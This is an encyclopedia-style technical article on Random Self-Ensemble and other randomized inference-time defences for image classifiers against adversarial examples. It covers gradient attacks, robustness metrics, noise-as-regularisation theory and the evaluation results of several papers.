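# Random Self-Ensemble and other defences that add fixed random noise at inference

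## Adversarial examples and classifiers that answer at random

Random Self-Ensemble (RSE) is a method that protects image-classifying neural networks against inputs built to fool them. Liu, Cheng and colleagues proposed it in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017). To make a prediction, the network runs several times on the same image, adding random noise to the signals passing through it on each run, and averages the results. A person chooses the strength of the noise, which stays fixed during training. Several other defences from the same period also rely on randomness at prediction time. Researchers have disagreed ever since about how much protection the randomness gives, partly because they use "accuracy" to mean different things.

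### Small changes that cause mistakes

An image classifier takes pixel values and returns a score for each class on a fixed list; its prediction is the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to lower a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which is large when the network assigns a low probability to the correct label $y$ of an image $x$. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier misclassifies it.

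*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples". It also compared adversarial changes with random noise on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the targeted networks' accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but 51% of them still got the right label.

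Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained this gap with a linear model. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of $d$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$, and an attacker may shift each input by at most $\epsilon$. If the attacker shifts every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the shifts add up and the sum moves by $\epsilon m d$. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and if the weights all have equal size, they typically move the sum by $\epsilon m \sqrt{d}$. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has $d = 3{,}072$ values, so in this simple case the attacker moves the sum about 55 times as far as random shifts typically do.

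A network can tolerate random noise much larger than the adversarial change it is supposed to resist, so a defence can add some noise. But tolerating random noise does not mean that the network can resist a change chosen by an attacker.

Two limits on the change $\delta$ dominate the literature. The largest-change limit, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, caps how far any single pixel value may move. Digital images usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the common limit of 8/255 (on the scale from 0 to 1) lets every value move by up to eight steps. Some papers count in steps and write the same limit as 8. The Euclidean limit instead caps

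$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2},$$

which allows a large change to a few pixels or a tiny change to many. Moving all 3,072 values of a small colour image by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74. Turning one grey pixel from black to white gives a length of only 1, though it overshoots the 8/255 limit about thirtyfold. A robustness figure under one limit therefore does not convert into a figure under the other. Neither distance matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, acknowledged when they used both.

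### Attacks that follow the gradient

Most attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, $\nabla_x L$, which gives the direction in which each pixel should move to make the network more wrong. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step of the full permitted size:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

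Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\Pi$ moves the result back to the nearest permitted image. Under the largest-change limit, this means clipping each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Their evidence came from ordinary networks, in which the same image always gives the same gradient, whereas adding random noise makes the gradient vary from one run to the next.

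The Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack looks for the smallest change $\delta$ to an input $x$ that causes a mistake, by minimising $\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot g(x+\delta)$. The function $g$ compares the network's raw class scores and falls to zero once a wrong class has the highest score. A search over the constant $c$ balances keeping the change small against making the attack work.

The standard measure of a defence is robust accuracy, the share of all test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that it classifies correctly. An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack may find mistakes that the first one missed. For example, a training method called defensive distillation had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's new attacks succeeded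 on every image they tried.

The most direct defence is to put the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote this adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big],$$

where $S$ is the set of permitted changes. The inner maximisation is the attack, which in practice means running PGD on each training image. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images that come out. Their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, against the strongest attacks in their tests.

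Goodfellow and colleagues compared training on FGSM examples with training on random noise. Without any defence, their MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples, and adversarial training reduced that to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size instead had almost no effect, leaving the error at 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. The experiment did not test networks that also add noise at prediction time, as RSE and related defences do.

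### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the network, its weights and the distribution of any noise it uses, and lacks only the noise values that the network will draw in future. Carlini and Wagner called the assumption of full access conservative and realistic, because an attacker who can only send queries can train a substitute network, attack the substitute and use the resulting adversarial examples against the real target.

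A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. These may be just the winning label or, as Silva and Najafirad (2020) allow in *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*, may include the score of every class. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge of the system, but surveys disagree about which part. Silva and Najafirad's attacker may know the type of model but has no access to the dataset, whereas the attacker in Gupta and Passerone (2025), *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, has training data but does not know the architecture. A grey-box result therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind of attacker was used.

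An attacker can have all the weights of a noisy network and still run a standard attack that ignores the noise. White-box access helps little unless the attacker uses it to build an adaptive attack, which is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces.

### Three numbers for one randomized classifier

The output of a randomized classifier depends on the input and on a random draw made at prediction time. A draw is one sample of all the random noise used in one pass through the network. Here $f(x, r)$ is the class the classifier returns on input $x$ when the noise takes the values $r$. Liu and colleagues write the noise as $\epsilon$, which most attack papers use for the limit on the change to the input. With fixed noise, the designer sets the distribution and strength by hand, but the network still draws fresh values for every pass.

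For such a classifier it no longer makes sense to ask whether an input gets the right label. The input, adversarial or not, has a probability of getting it:

$$p(x) = \Pr_r\,[\,f(x, r) = y\,].$$

Papers summarise $p$ in at least three ways, often without saying which.

- Accuracy on one draw is the average of $p(x)$ over the test set. It answers the question of how often a single noisy pass is right.
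- Accuracy after averaging comes from running the network many times on the same input, adding up the class scores (as RSE does) or counting votes, and giving one answer. With enough draws the answer hardly varies. Under voting, an input then counts as correct whenever the right class is the most frequent one, however narrow its lead.
- The chance of surviving $N$ attempts is the probability that the classifier is right every time when someone submits the same input $N$ times. The draws are independent, so this is $p(x)^N$ for each input, again averaged over the test set.

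These three measures can differ greatly. Two classifiers might both score 60% on one draw. In the first, every input has $p = 0.6$. Averaging over many draws raises its accuracy to nearly 100%, because the right class almost always wins the vote, but an attacker who keeps resubmitting will eventually get a mistake on every input. In the second, 60% of the inputs have $p = 1$ and the rest have $p = 0$. Randomness never changes whether its answers are correct, so it scores 60% on all three measures.

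Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) drew attention to the third number in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. Their attacker needs no gradients or skill, only the ability to submit the same image repeatedly. Averaging helps against this attacker because it pushes the probability of a correct answer towards 0 or 1 for most inputs. For inputs that stay in between, the chance of at least one wrong answer grows with each attempt. The third number is relevant if one mistake is enough for the attacker and attempts are easy to repeat, but not if the attacker gets only one try.

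Evaluations also differ in their choice of test images. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tested only on 5,000 images that all their undefended networks already classified correctly, so those networks start from 100% accuracy. Accuracy measured this way is higher than robust accuracy over a whole test set, so the two are not directly comparable.

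### Why noise looked promising

In a gradient attack on a randomized classifier, the attacker computes a gradient under one draw $r$ of the noise and fits the change to that draw, but the network then answers under another draw $r'$. If the loss depends strongly on the draw, a change that works for $r$ may fail for $r'$, and successive steps of PGD may move in conflicting directions because each is computed under different noise. Liu and colleagues gave this as one of two reasons for adding noise at prediction time. The other was to supply varied outputs for averaging.

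Xie and colleagues reasoned similarly about a defence that randomly resizes and pads each image before it reaches the network. They argued that iterative attacks overfit to the exact network they target, and that the attacker cannot know which transformation comes next. In one test, the attacker did not know that the random layers existed. The C&W attack fooled a standard network on every image, but the same network with random resizing and padding classified 96.9% of those adversarial images correctly.

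Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, argued for randomness by treating attack and defence as a game in which one side's loss is the other's gain. The best strategy in such games is generally a random one. The paper also noted that an attacker can respond by estimating the average gradient over many random draws and following it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) used this kind of averaging, called expectation over transformation (EOT), to get past the resizing defence of Xie and colleagues. An attacker seldom needs to attack all 12,528 of that defence's random patterns at once, which Xie and colleagues had thought computationally impossible. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), an example that consistently fools the network over a moderate number of draws will often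 fool it on new ones too.

A noisy network may have high robust accuracy because it makes fewer mistakes near its test inputs, or because the attack failed when its gradients were uninformative, which researchers call gradient masking or obfuscated gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues argued in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that masking is often the main source of robustness in defences that inject noise.

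*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) makes a theoretical case for randomization, arguing that for any given deterministic classifier, some randomized classifier can have lower worst-case risk. This conflicts with the objection from Lucas and colleagues less than it seems to, because the risk is an expected error over the random choice. It corresponds to accuracy on one draw and does not account for repeated attempts. The existence of a good random mixture of classifiers also does not mean that Gaussian noise inside an existing network produces one.

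Anyone who builds or judges a fixed-noise defence therefore has to work out how the noise changes both the network and the attacker's gradient. They also have to ask why a person should set the strength of the noise when training sets nearly everything else in the network. In practice, the most important question is how much robustness remains against an attacker who knows about the noise and plans for it.

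## Building and training a network with noise layers

RSE changes an ordinary image classifier in one respect: it disturbs the input to every convolution. A convolution slides small filters over an image, or over the output of an earlier layer, and produces one grid of numbers per filter. Liu and colleagues put a noise layer, which adds random noise to whatever passes through it, in front of each convolution. If the numbers $h$ arrive at the noise layer, the convolution receives

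$$\tilde h = h + r, \qquad r \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

so each number gets its own Gaussian error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$.

Much of the testing of Random Self-Ensemble used VGG16, a network with thirteen convolutional layers, on CIFAR-10. The first noise layer comes before the first convolution and adds noise to the pixels, while the later ones add noise to intermediate results. For VGG16, the noise strength is 0.2 on the pixels and 0.1 on the intermediate results, with pixel values between 0 and 1. For one 32×32 colour image, the first noise layer draws 3,072 random values, and the second draws 65,536 because the first convolution has 64 filters.

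### Training on single draws, predicting from many

For each training image, the program draws fresh values for all the noise layers, runs the image through the noisy network, computes the gradient with those values held constant, and updates the weights.

Let $q_c(x, r)$ be the probability that the network assigns to class $c$ when it sees image $x$ under draw $r$. The usual training loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is $-\log q_y(x, r)$ for the correct class $y$. Over $N$ training images, RSE therefore minimises

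$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_r \big[ -\log q_{y_i}(x_i, r) \big],$$

with a single draw standing in for the expectation at each step. To make a prediction, the network runs $n$ times on the same image and returns the class with the highest average probability:

$$\hat y(x) = \arg\max_c \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} q_c(x, r_j).$$

Liu and colleagues describe RSE as an ensemble of infinitely many models, one for each possible draw of the noise. An ordinary ensemble stores every member separately, and they calculate that 100 copies of AlexNet, at 240 MB each, would need 24 GB. RSE stores one set of weights however many draws it uses. But its members differ only in their noise, so they are much more alike than separately trained networks, and a mistake caused by the weights will tend to appear in all of them.

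The noise does not have to be Gaussian. Liu and colleagues also allow noise that is switched on at random for each number. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) retested RSE under the name RobustNet and found that Gaussian, uniform and Laplace noise gave about the same robustness, and that the strength of the noise mattered more than its distribution.

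### Why the averaged prediction stays accurate

Training lowers the loss of individual noisy passes, whereas prediction uses their average. Liu and colleagues connect the two with Jensen's inequality. The function $-\log$ is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards, so the average of its values is never smaller than its value at the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_r \big[ -\log q_y(x, r) \big] \;\ge\; -\log \mathbb{E}_r \big[ q_y(x, r) \big].$$

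The left side is the training loss on an image, and the right side is the loss of the averaged prediction. Suppose there are only two equally likely noise draws, which give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the correct class. The left side is the mean of their losses, 0.105 and 0.693, which is 0.399. The right side is the loss of the averaged probability, 0.7, which is 0.357. The two sides would be equal if both draws gave 0.7, so the gap reflects how much the predictions differ between draws.

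The bound implies that if the mean loss on an image is below $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, the averaged probability of the correct class is above one half. The network therefore classifies the image correctly once it averages over enough noise draws. Liu and colleagues extend this result from training images to test images with a standard generalisation bound.

The last step of the derivation weakens it by replacing the correct class on the right-hand side with the class that the network predicts. The inequality still holds, because the predicted class has the highest averaged probability, but the right-hand side now measures only confidence and can be low even when the prediction is wrong. If the averaged probabilities are 0.3 for the correct class and 0.6 for a wrong one, the loss on the correct class is 1.20, while the final quantity is 0.51. Only the inequality before this step supports the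 method.

The argument follows *Regularizing Deep Neural Networks by Noise* (Noh, You and colleagues, 2017), which studied noise as a way to prevent overfitting. The paper also showed how to tighten the bound by drawing the noise $S$ times for each training image and averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm. In the example above, two independent draws per step would give an expected loss of 0.378, between the single-draw value of 0.399 and the limit of 0.357. The gradient then gives more weight to draws that assign the correct class a higher probability. If the two draws in a step give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their weights are 0.64 and 0.36, whereas ordinary training counts them equally.

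Noh and colleagues tested this on dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Eight draws per step reduced the test error from 3.88% to 3.55% on CIFAR-10, and from 19.12% to 17.63% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Training four times as long with one draw per step gave higher errors, 4.48% and 20.70%, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain. The networks were tested without noise or attacks. RSE trains on one draw per step, and these results suggest that using $S$ draws might improve its clean accuracy somewhat, though each image would then require $S$ forward and backward passes.

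The bound explains why a network with noise layers can still classify ordinary images well, but it doesn't show that the network resists attacks. Jensen's inequality holds at every input, including an adversarial one, yet training lowers its left side only at the training images. If an attacker finds a nearby image on which most noisy passes have a high loss, the averaged prediction can have a high loss too.

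### What the noise adds to the loss

Liu and colleagues' second argument does concern robustness. Fix an image and its label, and treat the loss as a function $\ell(r)$ of the noise alone. For small noise, a Taylor expansion around zero gives

$$\ell(r) \approx \ell(0) + g^\top r + \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^\top H r,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the noise and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Now average over the noise. The linear term disappears because the noise has mean zero. In the quadratic term, the products $r_i r_j$ of different noise values average to zero and each square $r_i^2$ averages to $\sigma^2$, which leaves only the diagonal of $H$:

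$$\mathbb{E}_r[\ell(r)] \approx \ell(0) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2} \, \mathrm{Tr}(H).$$

The trace $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries, and it measures how sharply the loss curves upwards, added up over all the directions in which the noise can push. When layers have different noise strengths, each layer contributes its own term, weighted by its own $\sigma^2$. Training with noise thus resembles training without noise plus a penalty on curvature. (A preprint by Liu and colleagues has the squared Frobenius norm of the Hessian, the sum of all its squared entries, in place of the trace. The conference version has the trace, which is correct.)

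The expansion assumes small noise, but the noise in RSE is not obviously small. With $\sigma = 0.2$ on the pixels, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a typical Euclidean length of $0.2\sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 11$, compared with 1.74 for a change of 8/255 to every pixel value. The formula is therefore more useful for showing which direction noise pushes the weights than for estimating the loss.

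### From curvature to slope

Liu and colleagues conclude that RSE is equivalent to "Lipschitz regularization". A function's Lipschitz constant is the maximum rate at which it can change. If the loss has a small Lipschitz constant, a small change to the image can raise the loss only slightly. To reach this conclusion, they assume that the loss is convex, use the fact that the trace of a convex function's Hessian is at least as large as the Hessian's largest entry, and then replace the trace with the Lipschitz constant.

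The step does not work as written. The loss of a deep network is not convex in the noise, so $H$ can have large positive and large negative curvatures that cancel in the trace. Even if the loss were convex, the largest entry of the Hessian limits how fast the slope changes, whereas the Lipschitz constant limits the slope itself. For example, the linear loss $\ell(r) = a^\top r + b$ is convex and has zero Hessian, but its Lipschitz constant is $\|a\|_2$, which can be arbitrarily large. Gaussian noise does not change the expected value of this loss, so noisy training would do nothing to reduce the slope. The trace is also measured only at the training images, while a Lipschitz constant has to hold everywhere.

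Part of the argument can be rescued by using the form of the cross-entropy loss. Let $z_c$ be the raw score of class $c$, which the network turns into the probability $q_c$, and let $J_c$ be the gradient of that score with respect to the noise. These gradients are the rows of a matrix $J$, called the Jacobian. By the chain rule, the Hessian splits into two parts:

$$H = J^\top \big(\mathrm{diag}(q) - q q^\top\big) J \;+\; \sum_c \big(q_c - \mathbf{1}[c = y]\big)\, \nabla_r^2 z_c,$$

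where $\mathbf{1}[c = y]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first part is the Gauss-Newton term, which contains only first derivatives of the scores. Its trace is

$$\sum_c q_c \,\big\| J_c - \bar J \big\|_2^2, \qquad \bar J = \sum_c q_c J_c.$$

This quantity is never negative, and it is large when small changes move the scores of competing classes apart. With two classes, it reduces to $q(1-q)\,\|\nabla m\|_2^2$, where $q$ is the probability of the correct class and $m$ is its lead in raw score over the other. To first order, an attacker who can change the image by up to $\rho$ in Euclidean distance can reduce this lead by at most $\rho\,\|\nabla m\|_2$, where the gradient is taken with respect to the pixels. Penalising the squared gradient is therefore relevant to robustness, whether or not the loss is convex.

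Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, reached the same penalty for noise on the inputs. His version for cross-entropy is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2} \sum_i \frac{1}{q(1-q)} \left(\frac{\partial q}{\partial x_i}\right)^2,$$

averaged over the data. It becomes the two-class formula above after a change from probabilities to scores, since $\partial q / \partial x_i = q(1-q)\, \partial m / \partial x_i$.

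Bishop also dealt with the second part of the Hessian, which can be negative. A sufficiently flexible network trained on enough data outputs the true probability of each class, up to a correction of order $\sigma^2$. The factor $q_c - \mathbf{1}[c = y]$ then averages to about zero over the possible labels, even if individual errors are large, so the second part vanishes at the minimum. His proof assumes small noise and large datasets. The second part can be ignored for a simpler reason in networks built from rectified linear units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. With the normalisation constants held fixed, the scores of these networks are piecewise linear in the noise, so their second derivatives are zero except at the kinks.

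Noise at every layer, as in RSE, leads to a sum of such penalties. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, derived it for a network with noise at every layer except the last:

$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_k \sigma_k^2 \, \mathrm{Tr}\big( J_k^\top A J_k \big) + \text{higher-order terms}, \qquad A = \mathrm{diag}(q) - q q^\top,$$

where $J_k$ contains the derivatives of the scores with respect to the numbers at layer $k$. They then measured how much the higher-order terms matter. In six-layer networks with 256 units per layer, the penalty was larger than the remainder for every one of 250 random initialisations, at noise variances from 0.1 to 4, and it stayed larger over the first 100 training steps. Networks trained on the explicit penalty, without any noise, also had nearly the same test loss during training as networks trained with noise of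 variance 0.1. This is good evidence that the penalty captures the main effect of the noise in those networks. It is weaker evidence for VGG16, which is deeper and has a different structure, and the measurements of the remainder cover only the start of training.

The sum affects later layers more than earlier ones, because a layer's derivative appears in the penalty for its own noise and in the penalty for all the noise added before it. In VGG16 with RSE, the derivative of the first convolution appears in one term, while that of the thirteenth appears in thirteen. Camuto and colleagues found a corresponding pattern in networks with rectified linear units, where later layers learned smoother functions than earlier ones.

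### How far the penalty reaches

The factor $q(1-q)$ limits the Gauss-Newton penalty. It is 0.25 when the network is undecided and about 0.01 when it gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, so confidently classified images contribute little. The factor is equally small when the network is confidently wrong, because the cross-entropy loss is then nearly linear in the lead $m$, and a linear loss has no Gauss-Newton penalty.

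A network might seem able to avoid the penalty by multiplying all its scores by ten. Its confidence rises, $q(1-q)$ collapses, and the formula returns a penalty near zero, although the images are no further from the decision boundary. A simple case shows why this does not work with real noise. Suppose there are two classes, noise falls only on the pixels, and the lead is linear, $m(r) = m + a^\top r$. One noisy pass is then right with probability

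$$\Phi\!\left( \frac{m}{\sigma \|a\|_2} \right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The ratio $m/\|a\|_2$ is the Euclidean distance from the image to the decision boundary. Multiplying the scores by ten changes $m$ and $\|a\|_2$ equally and leaves the probability where it was. It also makes each wrong pass more costly, so the full noisy loss keeps pushing the boundary away even after the second-order formula has gone quiet.

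In the same linear case, for one noisy pass to be right about 98% of the time, the boundary has to be $2\sigma$ away, which is 0.4 when $\sigma = 0.2$. Noise with a typical length of 11 therefore produces a margin of only about 0.4 against a change chosen by an attacker. This is consistent with the failure of training with random noise in Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST experiment, since only the component of the noise towards the boundary helps the network learn to resist the attack. Real networks are not linear, and RSE also adds noise in its inner layers, so the 0.4 is only illustrative and the margin for VGG16 may differ.

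### Removing one part at a time

The penalty acts through the weights, so if it fully explained the robustness, a network trained with noise would stay robust after the noise was removed. Liu and colleagues tested this by comparing four VGG16 networks on CIFAR-10, with noise in both training and prediction, only in training, only in prediction, or in neither.

Adding noise only at prediction time cut clean accuracy from about 92% to about 20%, even after averaging over draws. Guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. The network had not been trained to keep its class scores stable when every layer's input is disturbed, and the disturbances accumulate over thirteen convolutions. Averaging cannot fix this because it removes the variation between noisy passes but keeps the errors they share.

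Dziedzic and Krishnan suggest, as a rough rule, that a network needs to be trained with the noise once the noise's standard deviation approaches that of the values it is added to. The change can be abrupt. When they added noise to a network's weights at prediction time, a standard deviation of 0.01 barely lowered clean accuracy, but 0.02 lowered it to chance, and the network had to be trained with the noise to recover.

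The network with noise only in training was less accurate than full RSE under weak attacks. Liu and colleagues take this as proof that averaging at prediction time is crucial. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because without noise at prediction time the network no longer averages, it receives cleaner inputs than it trained on, and the attacker gets the same gradient on every pass. The drop in accuracy could come from a worse classifier or a more effective attack. The C&W attack in the conference paper accounts for the randomization, which makes the comparison fairer but does not separate the causes.

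Dziedzic and Krishnan also varied where they added the noise, again testing VGG16 on CIFAR-10 against the C&W attack. Adding noise before every convolution (0.2 on the pixels and 0.1 in the inner layers) gave higher robust accuracy than adding it only to the pixels or only in the inner layers. Part of the gain could come from the larger total amount of noise. They partly checked for this by raising the pixel-only noise to 0.3, which still did worse than noise throughout the network.

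### How many draws to average

Liu and colleagues tried up to 50 draws and found that clean accuracy rises quickly with the first few and levels off at about ten. It levels off sooner when the noise is weaker. This is roughly as expected, because the random error in an average of $n$ independent draws shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Ten draws cut the error to about a third of its value for one draw, and fifty cut it to about a seventh. Once the remaining error is smaller than the gap between the top two classes on most images, further draws rarely change the predicted class.

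Whether averaging helps against an attack depends on the attack's strength. Liu and colleagues compared the average prediction from 50 noise draws with the prediction from one, using the C&W attack, whose constant $c$ sets how much weight the attacker puts on causing a mistake. Below $c = 0.4$, averaging raised accuracy by about eight percentage points. Above $c = 1$, where changes to the image had an average Euclidean length above 0.93, averaging lowered accuracy. They suggest that most noisy passes are wrong under a strong attack, so the average is wrong too, while a single pass still has some chance of being right.

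A majority vote shows the same effect. With only one rival class, a vote among 11 passes is right about 92% of the time if each pass is right 70% of the time, but only about 8% of the time if each pass is right 30% of the time. Dziedzic and Krishnan give the same explanation and conclude that averaging is not an appropriate way to increase robustness. That seems fair for strong attacks, but using a single pass does little to stop them either. If a single pass is right 30% of the time, the chance that it classifies the same image correctly three times in a row is under 3%.

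Averaging over ten noise draws takes ten forward passes per prediction, and the 50 draws in Liu and colleagues' main comparisons take 50. A graphics processor can run these passes in parallel, which shortens the wait but does not reduce the arithmetic. The passes cannot share any layers, because the noise enters before the first convolution. Training takes little more computation than usual, since each image still needs one forward and one backward pass and the only addition is generating the noise. Liu and colleagues report that adversarial training with a multi-step attack takes about ten times as long as training RSE. That extra time is spent only once, whereas RSE repeats its draws for every image it classifies.

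## Other ways to add fixed randomness at inference

RSE adds noise before every convolution. Other defences change the image at random, switch off parts of the network, or put a second network in front of the classifier. Some work on an existing classifier, while others need retraining. Retraining protects clean accuracy, but it pushes the network to respond similarly on every random draw, which leaves less variation to hinder an attacker.

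### Randomizing the image

Xie and colleagues' defence resizes each image to a random side length between 299 and 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a 331-by-331 frame and fills the rest with zeros. The designer chooses the range of sizes and the size of the frame. The team tested the defence on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, using classifiers that take 299-by-299 images. On images that the undefended networks all classified correctly, Inception-v3 with the defence was right 97.3% of the time and Inception-ResNet-v2 99.3%, with one pass per image and no retraining. For a competition in 2017, the team narrowed the range to 310–330 pixels, mirrored images at random and averaged the outputs of 30 passes.

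They also tried random changes of brightness, saturation, hue and contrast, which were much less effective. On the same C&W images, random brightness scored 34.5%, compared with 96.9% for resizing and padding. The networks had probably learned to ignore brightness changes because they had seen the same ones during ordinary training.

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested five transformations. JPEG compression and rounding pixel values to 3 bits involve no randomness, but the other three can:

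- Random cropping takes 30 crops of 90 by 90 pixels from a 224-by-224 image, enlarges each to full size and averages the predictions.
- Total variation minimisation drops pixel values with probability 0.5 and reconstructs the image from the rest. The reconstruction $z$ minimises $\|M \odot (z - x)\|_2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z)$, where $M$ is 1 for the values it keeps and 0 for the others, and $\mathrm{TV}$ adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. With $\lambda = 0.03$, small adversarial changes tend to disappear along with other fine detail.
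- Quilting rebuilds the image from a database of one million clean patches, each 5 by 5 pixels. For each patch of the input it finds the $K$ most similar patches in the database and picks one at random.

With $K = 1$ quilting is deterministic, and Guo and colleagues used that version in some of their experiments. They argue that total variation minimisation and quilting hinder attackers both through randomness and because they are hard to differentiate through. Both defences work on an ordinary network but do better on one trained with transformed images. In the "gray-box" tests, the attacker had the network's weights but did not know about the transformations, so those tests are weak evidence about an attacker who plans for them.

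Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, combined many weak defences of this kind. Their method, BaRT, has a pool of 25 transformations, including JPEG compression, added noise, swirling and changes of contrast. It picks up to ten for each image and applies them in random order with random parameters, as Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) describe in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*. The designers had to set many parameter ranges by hand, such as 55 to 95 for JPEG quality. They adjusted these ranges by eye on ten training images until they felt they could still reliably tell what each image showed.

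BaRT also requires fine-tuning the classifier. Even with this fine-tuning, clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76% to 65%, according to a company post by NVIDIA. The post, *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, describes sending one transformed image to the classifier. Sitawarin and colleagues argue that researchers still lack reliable tools for measuring how robust such defences are.

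Mixup Inference, which Pang, Xu and Zhu proposed in 2019, blends the input with other images. It needs a network trained with mixup, a method that blends pairs of training images and blends their labels in the same proportion. To classify an image $x$, the defence draws a clean image $x_s$, gives the network

$$\tilde x = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)\, x_s,$$

and averages the outputs over several choices of $x_s$. The designer sets $\lambda$, the number of blends, and whether the clean images come from the class that the network first predicted or from other classes. If an attacker has added $\delta$ to the image, only $\lambda\delta$ reaches the network. But the original image shrinks by the same factor, so in a purely linear classifier the blend would gain nothing. Any benefit has to come from the way a real network bends between images.

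### Counting the resize-and-pad patterns

The defence of Xie and colleagues has 12,528 possible outcomes for each image. An image resized to side length $s$ can start at any of $331 - s + 1$ positions across and as many down, so the total is

$$\sum_{s=299}^{330} (332 - s)^2 = 33^2 + 32^2 + \dots + 2^2 = 12{,}528.$$

The smallest size accounts for 1,089 of these patterns and the largest for only four, so the patterns are not equally likely if the defence picks the size uniformly and then the position uniformly. Two passes would then use the same pattern about once in 1,700 tries, as often as if the defence chose uniformly among roughly 1,700 patterns.

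Even the smaller number is a poor measure of how much the attacker's gradient varies. Two patterns with the same size and neighbouring positions give the network the same resized image, shifted by one pixel. A convolution applies the same filters everywhere, so most of the computation shifts too, and backpropagating to the original image undoes the shift. If the network responded identically to all 12,528 patterns for every image, all 12,528 gradients would be the same.

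What an attacker needs to know is how much the gradients have in common. Let $g_r$ be the gradient under pattern $r$, let $\bar g$ be its average over all patterns, and let

$$c = \frac{\|\bar g\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}_r \|g_r\|_2^2}.$$

If the attacker averages the gradients from $n$ random patterns, the squared cosine of the angle between the result and $\bar g$ is roughly

$$\frac{c}{c + (1-c)/n}.$$

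Suppose $c = 0.2$, so the gradients point in largely different directions. One pattern then gives a cosine of about 0.45, and 21 patterns give about 0.92. The formula does not depend on the total number of patterns.

Xie and colleagues did not measure $c$, but some of their experiments bear on it. They built adversarial images against 21 fixed patterns at once and tested them on randomly drawn patterns. With FGSM steps of 10/255, Inception-v3 scored 30.4% on the 21 patterns and 32.8% on the random ones, so changes fitted to fewer than 0.2% of the patterns carried over almost completely. The C&W attack carried over less well, with 0.6% accuracy on the 21 patterns and 62.9% on the random ones, but it was still much stronger than when fitted to a single pattern, which had left accuracy at 97.4%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* attributes the remaining gap to overfitting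 to the fixed patterns, which an attacker avoids by drawing new ones.

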